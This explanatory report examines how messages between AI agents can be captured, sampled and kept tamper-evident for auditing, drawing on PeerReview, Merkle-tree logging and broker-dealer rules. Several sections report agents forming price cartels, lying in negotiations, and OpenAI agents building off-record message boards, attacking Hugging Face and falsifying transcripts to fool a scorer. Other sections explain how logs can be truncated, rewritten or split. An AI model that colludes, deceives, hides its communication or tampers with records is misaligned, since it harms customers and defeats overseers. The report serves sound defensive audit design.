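# Delayed, Sampled and Commit-Then-Reveal Auditing of Messages Between AI Agents

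## Agent messages and the choices in auditing them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools and can send messages to other agents. Companies use agents to write software, process claims and negotiate purchases. When several agents share a job or trade with one another, they do much of the work through messages. Auditing those messages means keeping a record of them and checking it against a rule, such as one in a law, a contract or a marketplace's terms. The auditor is the person, organisation or AI model that does the checking. The operator is the company or person that runs an agent. Operators usually control the machines that record their agents' messages.

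Live monitoring checks each message as an agent sends it, early enough to block the message or the action that follows. Delayed review checks recorded messages after delivery. In sampled review, the auditor reads only some of them. In a commit-then-reveal scheme, the sender also creates a short value (a commitment) when it sends each message. The commitment fixes the message's content without revealing it, and the sender discloses the content later if the auditor asks.

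### What agents send one another

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that Google published in 2025 for agents that delegate work to one another. More than 150 organisations now support it. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the standard's four kinds of object. An agent card states what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". A message consists of parts, each of which holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. An artifact is the result of a task. A message that holds only a web address is awkward to audit because the record contains the link but not the linked file.

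A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque. The agent that delegates a task sees the task's status changes and result, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A company with a complete record of its A2A traffic therefore knows what the agents sent each other, but has no record of why the other agent sent its messages.

Agents can influence one another without any message in this narrow sense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file system that both agents read and write. From talks with companies in mid-2026, they concluded that agents of different employees interacted mostly through shared documents, calendars and codebases. An audit that covers only addressed messages would miss those interactions,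 so "message" has to include what an agent writes to a shared file for another to read. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds delegated tasks, intermediate results and handovers to the things worth preserving.

Offers are harder to judge than tasks and results because an offer can be false without its text showing it. In a simulated vending business described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 emailed a competing supplier that the current price was $1.00 per soda, when it was paying its own supplier $1.35. The email alone looks like ordinary haggling, and a reader can detect the lie only by comparing it with the record of what the model had paid.

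### A running example

Suppose two companies compete for the same customers and also do lawful business with each other, such as trading surplus stock. Their agents exchange 1,000,000 messages a day, or between eleven and twelve every second. The average message is 500 tokens long, which makes 500 million tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Most of the messages concern stock and deliveries, but some arrange a forbidden agreement to keep prices high.

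The example is not yet common practice. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026. Even Pactum's agents, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, mostly match only one side of the example, because the suppliers are still human. However, large volumes of agent messages have appeared where nobody planned for them. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, von Arx and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

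An explicit price agreement is a favourable case for an auditor of messages. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from collusion through hidden signals and from tacit collusion, in which each pricing agent watches the other's prices and learns that undercutting does not pay. Tacit collusion leaves no incriminating message, so no scheme for reading messages, live or delayed, would catch it. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms (not language models), although the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication.

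### Why an overseer might not read everything live

The first difficulty is volume. A person reading 250 words a minute needs a minute and a half for a 500-token message, so reading one day of the example traffic would take 25,000 hours, or 3,125 eight-hour shifts. Having fewer people read faster does not solve the problem. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers under load come to trust automated output too readily and approve requests by reflex, and they warn that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past review.

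AI reviewers can read messages at this volume, so the remaining problems are cost and error. Even a review that covers every message can be unreliable, because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the agents it judges, particularly if both run on similar models.

Simple checks add little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking an agent's actions before execution added only single-digit milliseconds. A language model that has to read and weigh a message takes longer, and a human takes much longer. If two agents negotiate in 40 alternating messages, a three-second check on each adds two minutes to the negotiation, while a ten-minute human approval of each adds more than six and a half hours. Delay is thus mainly an argument against careful live monitoring. *Auditable Agents* also argues that blocking actions does not remove the need to audit them afterwards. An operator can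 combine live checks with later audits, since the paper's own pre-execution check also produces a tamper-evident record, meaning one in which later changes can be detected.

Monitoring every message live raises a confidentiality problem that faster computers will not solve. The monitor needs standing access to both companies' traffic, including their costs, customer data and bargaining positions. Neither company would normally give the other that access, and each has reason to hesitate before giving it to a third party, since it cannot take data back once shared. Limited disclosure is sometimes enough. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, which Reid and colleagues cite, 13 banks improved their fraud detection together by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

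### When to read, how much, and who sees the content first

Designing an audit involves three choices that people often conflate: when to read (live or later), how much to read (everything or a sample), and who can see the content before the audit. For the third choice, either everyone with access to the record can read the content at any time, or only the sender and recipient can read it until an opening, the step at which a party reveals a committed message along with the data that proves it matches its commitment.

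A delayed audit can therefore cover every message, not just a sample. For many purposes, the natural design is for an AI reviewer to read all of the day's messages overnight, so that no agent has to wait and no message is missed by chance. However, the companies can't block a message before it is delivered. The table shows how the choices combine in the running example, with a sample of one message in a hundred.

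| When | How much | Who can read before the audit | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | All | Everyone with access | A reviewer clears each of the 1,000,000 messages before delivery |
| Live | Sample | Everyone with access | The system holds 10,000 random messages until a reviewer clears them |
| Later | All | Everyone with access | An AI model reads the full day's record overnight |
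| Later | Sample | Everyone with access | An auditor draws 10,000 messages from a readable archive |
| Later | All | Nobody until an opening | The companies open everything after a quarter, when the prices are stale |
| Later | Sample | Nobody until an opening | The companies open 10,000 messages and keep 990,000 sealed |

The choices are independent, except that messages cannot be kept sealed if a reviewer reads all of them live, because the audit is immediate. If the reviewer reads only a sample live, the unselected messages can stay sealed.

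The sampling rate, written *p*, is the probability that a given message is selected for review; here it is 0.01. It can vary between messages. Brömme proposes handling routine traffic in periodic batches, and handling events such as data transfers, privilege changes and human approvals immediately and individually. His reasons are cost, noise and privacy. In the running example, the companies could send every message that mentions a price to the auditor and sample delivery notices at a low rate. But agents who know the rule can arrange prices in messages that look like delivery notices.

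### Agents, operators and auditors as possible cheats

An audit scheme has to work even when some parties are dishonest. Three parties may cheat, in different ways.

The agents may break the rule in the messages they send. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI models run competing vending machines at the same location, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, so the behaviour is not a fixed trait of such models. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may also begin to collude while they run, without an instruction from their operator or anyone else.

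The operator may falsify the record, most simply by leaving something out. Two tools that most audit logs use help explain why this works. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value. The same data always gives the same value, but changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same value under a sound hash function. An auditor who holds the old value can therefore recompute it from the stored message to check whether the message has been altered. A digital signature can be produced only by the holder of a secret key but verified by anyone, so it ties a record to whoever holds the key.

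Neither tool reveals a message that the operator never entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof. An omitted action changes none of the entries that the operator signed, so all the signatures and hashes still verify, and the auditor sees the same log as if the action had never happened. The paper cites a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

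Most of the tools in use do not address this threat. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), mainstream products for tracing agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, are designed for debugging and monitoring with a cooperative operator. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic recording of events for high-risk systems but does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Brömme notes that even with such protection, a log that the operator runs alone still requires others to trust the operator.

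When two companies each keep a copy of their traffic, they have a reason to expose gaps in each other's logs if their interests conflict. In an ordinary dispute over a delivery, for example, one side gains by producing a message that the other has lost. But if the companies agree to fix prices, both profit at their customers' expense, so both have a reason to drop the same messages from their logs.

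The auditor may also abuse its position. In the running example, an auditor could open messages outside the agreed sample and sell one company's cost figures to a rival. An auditor bribed by the two companies could tell them in advance which messages it will select, or read the price agreement and report nothing. Sealing message content limits an auditor's ability to pry, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to notice when an auditor is too lenient.

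### Four measures

The probability of detection is the chance that the audit finds a violation. It depends on whether the record contains the message, the probability *p* that the auditor selects it, and recall *r*, the probability that a reviewer who reads a violating message recognises it as one. Reading every message sets *p* to 1 but does not change *r*. The probability of detection also depends on what counts as a detection. A price agreement may take dozens of messages, and an auditor who recognises one of them has usually found the agreement.

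Detection delay is the time between a violating message and its recognition by someone able to respond. How much delay is tolerable depends on what can still be undone. Reid and colleagues observe that once an agent has committed its company to a deal with another company, its company cannot reverse the deal alone. They suggest clearance periods during which a transaction can still be cancelled. An overnight review is early enough for a deal that clears in three days, but only a live check can prevent the loss from a payment that is final within a second. The price agreement falls between these cases, because customers pay high prices for each day of delay, but a finding after a month can still end the agreement.

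Auditing takes storage, computation and reviewers' time, and false positives often account for a large share of the total. A false positive is an innocent message that a reviewer flags as a violation. Suppose that 100 of the day's 1,000,000 messages belong to the price agreement, and that an AI reviewer reads everything with a recall of 0.9 and flags 1% of innocent messages. It flags 90 of the 100, along with 9,999 innocent messages. Somebody has to look into all 10,089 flags, fewer than 1% of which are genuine.

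Content exposure is the amount of confidential material that people or systems other than the sender and recipient can see. Full review exposes 500 million tokens a day to the auditor. A sample of one in a hundred exposes about 5 million, provided the rest is sealed. If the auditor draws the sample from a readable archive, the auditor reads less, but everyone with access can still see everything. Investigating a flagged message increases exposure because the reviewer has to open the messages around it to learn, for example, whether "the usual level from Monday" refers to prices or stock.

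## Capturing every message

An audit can check only the messages that were recorded. In the running example, a log that contains 99% of the day's traffic is missing 10,000 messages, even if nobody can alter it. The price agreement needs only 100 messages, so all of them could be missing. How well the audit can detect violations depends on the share of violating messages the log captures, which is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what is missing. A server crash loses messages regardless of their content, but an agent or operator with something to hide leaves out specific ones.

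A log can also contain the wrong message. Brömme points out that a compromised logging system could suppress what an agent sent and record a harmless substitute. Any hashes and signatures the system added afterwards would protect the substitute.

### Three capture points

An operator can capture messages through the agent's own reports, in the software that runs the agent, or at a gateway between agents.

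The easiest way for the operator to capture messages is to tell the agent to write down each one it sends. This works even if the agent runs on a vendor's machines that the operator cannot inspect. The report may be wrong by accident, since a language model that summarises from memory can drop or reword details, and a dishonest agent can leave a message out. Self-reports are therefore mainly useful for explaining messages that another record already contains.

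The software around the agent gives a more exact record. A language model only produces text. A program around it, often called the harness or runtime, carries out the model's requests to run a command or send a message, and passes the results back. The harness can save every request and result word for word in a file called a transcript. Transcripts often include the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, so they can show why an agent sent a message. But the operator controls the harness and can edit its output, and an agent that can run code may be able to interfere with the harness. A transcript also covers only what passes between the model and the harness. If an agent starts a program that keeps sending messages in the background, the transcript records the command that started it but may not include the messages.

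A gateway is a separate machine that all messages between agents must pass through. It stores a copy of each message, numbers it and forwards it. The load is small, about 23 kilobytes of text a second in the running example. Neither the agent nor its harness can change the gateway's copy without breaking into the gateway, and the operator can't either if an independent body runs it. Brömme's further reason for proposing a gateway is that it can number messages as they pass. When many agents instead file their own records in parallel, the order of arrival may reflect network delays rather than the order of events.

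The gateway's record contains none of the agents' reasoning. If the agents encrypt their messages, the gateway can count and store them but not read them, which may suit companies that want to keep the content sealed. The gateway's designer also has to decide whether the agents stop communicating or continue unrecorded when the gateway breaks down.

An operator that uses both a harness and a gateway can compare their records. If a message crossed the gateway but is missing from the sender's transcript, the transcript is incomplete or false. If the transcript includes a message that never reached the gateway, either delivery failed or the agent used another route.

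### Signed receipts and sequence numbers

Two companies that trade with each other may have no gateway in common. Each can still make it risky for the other to lose a message by demanding a signed receipt. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed such a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to organisations that do not trust one another. A message goes through these steps:

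1. The sender enters the message in its own log with a sequence number.
2. The sender signs the number together with a hash that depends on this entry and all earlier ones, and attaches the signature to the message.
3. The recipient checks the signature and discards the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it logs the message with the sender's number and returns an acknowledgement with a signature of its own.
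4. The sender checks the acknowledgement and keeps it. If none arrives, the sender turns to the recipient's witnesses, which are nodes assigned to check the recipient, and they present the message to the recipient again.

Each side now holds the other's signature on a statement that the message is in the log. Suppose one company's agent offers 40 pallets of surplus stock in message 4,217, and the other company deletes the offer from its log after a dispute. The first company can produce the signed acknowledgement, which the second company's log no longer matches. The second company can't invent an offer either, because every entry for a received message has to include the sender's signature.

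Sequence numbers help an auditor who has only one of the logs. If the agents number their messages consecutively, a log that jumps from 4,216 to 4,218 is missing message 4,217. However, deleting the last messages of the day leaves no gap, so the two sides also need to sign a final message count. An operator can also renumber its log after a deletion unless someone else holds signatures over the old numbers. PeerReview requires only that the numbers increase, so a timestamp would work, and it relies on the signatures to reveal deletions.

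A dishonest party might instead keep two logs and show each partner a different one. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a node B has ten units of storage to lend. B grants five units to A and then, while A still holds them, eight to C. Neither A nor C has seen anything wrong, and B can show each of them a log in which it behaved correctly. But both hold B's signatures, which they forward to B's witnesses. The witnesses ask B for every entry between the lowest and highest numbers it has signed. B either kept two logs and has no single log that matches all the signatures, or kept one log, which shows that it granted thirteen units when it had only ten. The same check would catch an agent that sold the same surplus stock to two buyers.

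PeerReview marks a node as "exposed" when another node holds signed evidence that it broke the rules, and its design ensures that a node that followed the rules is never exposed. A node that fails to answer is only "suspected", because the network may have lost or delayed its reply, and the node can clear itself by answering later. In a market for agents, a missing acknowledgement might justify a query or a pause in trading, but probably not a penalty.

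The receipts are small. A signed statement in the 2007 system took up 156 bytes, so two for each message in the running example come to 312 megabytes a day, compared with about 2 gigabytes of text. Checking them takes more resources. If the system has to catch every violation, the traffic among nodes and witnesses grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limited the system to hundreds of nodes in experiments by Haeberlen and colleagues. If users accept a small chance of missing a violation, the traffic grows only logarithmically, and the system can be much larger.

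Some of PeerReview's conditions are harder to meet with AI agents than with storage servers. Each node needs a key tied to a lasting identity, since otherwise an exposed party can come back under a new name. Witnesses also check a node's conduct by replaying its logged inputs through a reference copy of its software. This works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, which language models often don't do. Agents can still use the receipts, which don't depend on the replay.

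### When both parties omit the message

Receipts protect the record only if at least one party wants the message to be in it. Haeberlen and colleagues show how they fail otherwise in another version of the lending example, where C breaks the rules by asking B for more storage before returning what it has. B can see the violation but does not report it. A, the honest node, receives only a correct reply from B and cannot expose C. Two companies that fix prices could hide their messages in the same way. Their agents would number and sign only the remaining messages, and the two logs would agree.

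Haeberlen and colleagues say that faults no honest node can observe have little practical relevance, because the colluding nodes behave toward the honest ones as if they were correct. This is reasonable for a storage network, where a fault would harm the members themselves, but less so for a price agreement, which harms customers who take no part in the messaging. The secret messages do change the prices that those customers see. If the pricing software always produced the same price from the same inputs, a witness could replay the logged inputs and find that they don't lead to the new price. But a language model might produce several different prices from the same inputs, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of secret messages.

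Preventing this kind of omission requires a record that neither party controls. Haeberlen and colleagues begin their design with a simplified system called FullReview, in which a trusted intermediary passes on every message and all honest nodes see the same messages in the same order. They call such an intermediary unrealistic for the networks they have in mind. A marketplace or employer that supplies the machines agents run on could more realistically fill this role, because it can try to block all other routes for messages. Its record is complete only if the agents find no way around the blocks.

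### Off-record messages between OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

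The agents built the board on Artifactory, a controlled gateway that OpenAI provided so that they could install software packages without direct internet access. The permissions needed to install packages also allowed an agent to create folders, and the agents wrote their messages as folder names. Other agents could read them because the service was not designed to isolate its users from one another.

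OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that it trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. A complete log of that tool would have contained none of the messages on the board. OpenAI believes that training with the tool encouraged the improvised channels, because agents learned that collaboration helps and then collaborated by other means where the tool was unavailable. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

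Agents had used an earlier board on Artifactory since May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after agents had taken control of it, but within days other agents had found a new way to leave notes there. When OpenAI responded to the attack later that month, it disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages.

Agents that could not finish their work by permitted means were the most likely to use the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An operator searching for off-record channels could therefore start with agents that are stuck.

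It was also hard to tell which agent had written each message. On the earlier board, agents used login details that OpenAI had given to all of them, and on the July board they chose their own names. METR's investigators had to match messages to transcripts to find out who wrote them. This would have been easier if each agent had signed its messages with its own key, as in PeerReview, although an off-record channel has no way to enforce signing.

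METR worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete the transcripts were, it drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done. It estimated that it had "a bit over 90%" of agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

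This method compares two records, so it cannot find messages missing from both. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. METR thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully. Agents also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR's scans of the transcripts suggest that such channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages. However, OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so the scans could easily have missed agents that communicated only through other channels.

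The investigators were fortunate that the board was on OpenAI's own server, where its messages remained readable. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed. They could not rule out that some had succeeded, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system by the time OpenAI made the copy.

OpenAI has responded mainly by closing routes. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and enforcing the limits at gateways and independent firewalls, with controls meant to stop agents from changing them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services such as Artifactory. Other controls raise an alert when something tries to get around the limits, and automated probes test whether the controls work. An auditor could use similar probes to check whether a record is complete, by sending a test message along a forbidden route.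 If the message arrives but is missing from the record, agents could have used the same route undetected.

### Falsified transcripts

METR found falsified entries, in which the recorded action or its result was not the real one, in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it evaluated. All the falsifications it found were small tests that were obvious to a reader. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its AI reviewers missed some cases it already knew about. It also can't rule out subtler falsifications that nobody noticed.

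The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their task in the permitted way, and they wanted to pass. OpenAI had not actually implemented this check. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In every case METR saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than people. METR did not compare them with agents that expected no check, but the agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. Announcing an audit may deter some violations, but it also gives agents a reason to tamper with the record.

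METR found no case of an agent successfully erasing earlier entries from its transcript. Some agents noticed that they could edit log files in their own working environment, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. A gateway would have given the investigators a record that was harder to falsify, but they learned the agents' intentions from the reasoning in the transcripts.

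OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. METR's statement is more specific because it is based on a count of transcripts.

Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and they lacked the safeguards of its commercial products, so they were not typical of the agents companies use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That experiment did not measure tampering with transcripts, so it is only indirect evidence of how often ordinary agents would try to tamper with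 them.

### Unrecorded messages at broker-dealers

Financial regulators have had a similar problem with messages between people. In the United States, Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep communications relating to their "business as such" for at least three years. The SEC has applied this rule, and a similar one for investment advisers, to iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal on employees' own phones (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, 2024). According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off Channel Communications*, texting about business is lawful in itself, but the firm has to keep a copy, and some apps by their nature make that difficult.

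Many firms did not keep copies. In one group of cases covered by Insurance Journal (2024), firms admitted that employees had sent personal text messages about the firm's business, including investment advice. Senior managers had exchanged such messages with junior staff they were supposed to supervise. This is the same collusion problem as in PeerReview, because the sender and the recipient both kept the message off the record. In some cases, one of them was responsible for enforcing the rule.

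The SEC brought the first of these cases in December 2021. By its own count, it has brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The total excludes fines from other regulators.

The SEC's current leadership has criticised these cases, which its predecessors brought, for identifying no direct harm to investors. This is a fair objection to the size of the penalties but a weaker one to the rule, because the missing messages might have contained the evidence of harm.

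The firms mainly complain that they cannot tell which messages they have to keep. The industry association SIFMA, in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers*, asked the SEC to define the scope more clearly and to add safe harbours, which are conditions under which a firm counts as compliant. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had put a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test on its agenda for October. A rule for agents would also have to define which messages to keep, and the definition would have to cover shared documents, calendar entries and even folder names. An operator can avoid the question by recording everything, but then it has to store and protect far more confidential material.

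The duty to keep messages is separate from the duty to review them. Under current rules, a senior employee must approve a broker-dealer's communications to retail customers before the firm uses them. In July 2026 FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, proposed replacing this requirement with risk-based supervision (freewritings.law, *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210*, 2026). A firm could then concentrate its reviewers on the riskier messages.

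Companies can shut off an agent's network connections, but they can't confiscate every employee's phone. However, an agent's working memory can disappear when its run ends, whereas a text message often stays on two phones, where an investigator may find it months later. An employee who texts off the record also risks dismissal, while a fine for an agent's unrecorded messages falls on its operator, who can respond only by changing the agent or closing the routes it uses.

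## Tamper-evident logs

After a gateway or harness captures a message, the operator usually keeps the record and may later have a reason to change it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to make such changes detectable when nobody trusts the party that writes the log. Outside auditors keep short summaries of the log and regularly ask the operator to prove that the current log is consistent with those summaries.

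### A chain of three messages

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain. The operator hashes each message, then hashes the result together with the value of the previous entry, so every value depends on all the earlier messages. The table shows a chain of three messages between the two companies in the running example, and what happens if one operator later changes "40 pallets" to "14 pallets" in the second message. The four-character values are invented. Real values from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

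| Entry | Original message | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We have surplus stock at $90 a pallet | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | We will take 40 pallets | b04a | 2f96 |
| 3 | Delivery is on Tuesday | 91d3 | e57b |

If the operator edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the value for entry 2 gets 2f96, while the log still contains b04a. If the operator also replaces b04a with 2f96, entry 3 no longer matches, because 91d3 depends on b04a. To hide the edit, the operator has to recompute every later value, which takes a moment and produces a consistent chain. Only someone who kept the old final value, 91d3, can tell that the log has changed.

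Hashes depend on exact bytes, not on meaning. Brömme warns that two systems can store the same message in different forms, for example with the fields in a different order, and get different hashes. The companies have to agree on an exact format before they start, or logs that nobody changed will look altered.

A chain is also an inefficient way to prove that one message is in the log. An auditor who holds only the final value needs a hash for every later entry to connect the message to that value. For a random message in a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculate that this takes 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. In the running example it would take about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes. This is a bigger problem for a customer or court that wants to check a single message than for an auditor who checks 10,000 messages a day and can download all the day's hashes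 once, at 32 megabytes.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four messages with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. The operator then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, a 32-byte value that depends on all four messages.

An inclusion proof shows that a message is in the log. For message 2, the operator sends the auditor the message, h1 and h34. The auditor, who already holds the root, then takes three steps:

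1. Hash message 2 to get h2.
2. Hash h1 and h2 together to get h12.
3. Hash h12 and h34 together and compare the result with the root.

If the values match, message 2 is in the log, since nobody has a practical way to find a different message that leads to the same root. The auditor sees only two hashes derived from the other three messages. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give room for 1,048,576 messages, so a proof for one of the 1,000,000 messages in the running example needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proofs in Crosby and Wallach's prototype took about 3 kilobytes for the log of 80 million events.

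A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the four-message log, and the log has since grown to eight messages. The new root is the hash of the old root and a value that covers messages 5 to 8. The operator sends that value, and the auditor hashes it with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first four messages have not changed. When the old log does not fill exactly half of the new tree, the proof needs more hashes, but only about 20 for a million messages.

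The tree can also support searches. Crosby and Wallach let each entry carry a mark, such as "important", and pass the mark up to every node above it. The hashes cover the marks too, so an auditor who asks for all the marked entries can check that the branches the operator left out contain none. In the running example, the companies could mark every message that mentions a price, and the auditor could confirm that the operator had handed over all of them. The proof covers only marked messages, so it would miss a price disguised as a delivery date.

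Tamper-evident logging needs little computing power for the running example, which produces fewer than twelve events a second. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 a second on one processor core.

### Attacks that remain

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the entries covered by a value that somebody outside the operator's control already holds. This value is the root of a tree or the final value of a chain. An operator that has not yet given anyone a root can rewrite the entire log, as with the edited chain above. In the running example, an operator that hands over a root after every 100 messages has, on average, less than nine seconds to rewrite an entry before it is fixed, while one that hands over a root each midnight can rewrite the whole day's entries until then. Likewise, an intruder cannot secretly change entries covered by roots already handed over, but can write false entries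 after breaking in.

Crosby and Wallach require anyone who submits an entry to pass the resulting root to outside auditors immediately. This guards against a submitter who behaves honestly at first and later helps the operator tamper with the log. For example, two companies under investigation for price fixing might agree to replace the March records in both their archives. An auditor who has held the March roots since March would detect the change, although the companies could have kept the messages out of the log in the first place.

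An operator can also cut entries off the end of a log, and the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of this weakness in which the researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events caught all ten, because the verifier compared the entries with hashes stored when each batch closed. An intruder who can also replace those stored hashes could still shorten the log, and the paper notes that detecting this after a break-in requires a copy kept elsewhere. An auditor who holds a Merkle root for 1,000,000 entries will notice if the operator later presents only 999,900, because no consistency proof can show that the shorter log extends the longer one.

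The third attack is a split view, in which the operator shows different logs to different auditors. Each log can grow without contradicting the roots that its own auditors have seen. As in PeerReview, the people who hold the evidence have to be in contact, directly or through witnesses. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Scalable Log Auditing on Private Blockchains via Lightweight Log-Fork Prevention* that preventing split views among auditors who do not communicate requires a trusted third party. Auditors who communicate need only find two different roots that the operator signed for the same number of entries. An honest operator never signs such a pair, so the signatures are evidence against the operator.

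### Witnesses, published roots and timestamps

An outside witness can store the latest root for all auditors and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Unlike the witnesses in PeerReview, it does not need to check how anyone behaved. If all auditors accept only roots signed by this witness, the operator cannot show them different logs without the witness's help. Using several witnesses with conflicting interests makes such collusion harder. In the running example, the two companies would be poor witnesses for each other, but a customers' association or a competition authority would have no reason to cover up a price agreement.

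The operator can instead publish its roots where everyone sees the same thing. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers, and several recent designs use public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* test, the verifier detected none of the split views until the system published its roots on a blockchain, and then detected all of them.

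An external timestamping authority signs a hash of the log together with the current time. As Brömme explains for blockchain records, this proves that the log existed by that time, but not exactly when it was written. An operator that rewrites its March log in June can get only a June timestamp for the new version. However, the authority signs whatever hash it receives, so an operator could obtain timestamps for two conflicting logs on the same day. It could also cut off the end of a log and discard the latest timestamp. Timestamps therefore defend well against backdating, but they help against the other attacks only if someone other than the operator collects and compares them.

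All three remedies depend on people using them. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," Crosby and Wallach write, because an operator that knows nobody will check a particular root can change the entries under it. Auditors can check a random selection of roots instead of all of them, and will very likely detect repeated tampering as long as every root has some chance of being selected.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

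The web already has a large public system of tamper-evident logs. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a web address belongs to the holder of a particular key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a mistake by any one of them can endanger every site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

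The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs based on Merkle trees. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof of entry in at least two logs. The logs allow the owner of an address to find a false certificate and alert others, but they do not prevent one from being issued.

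Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed the matching secret key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not.

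All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes and another four after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still valid on 3 September 2025, when Zhang (2025) described them in *Incident Report* on a public mailing list. The oldest of these dated from May, and the first of the twelve had appeared more than eighteen months before the report.

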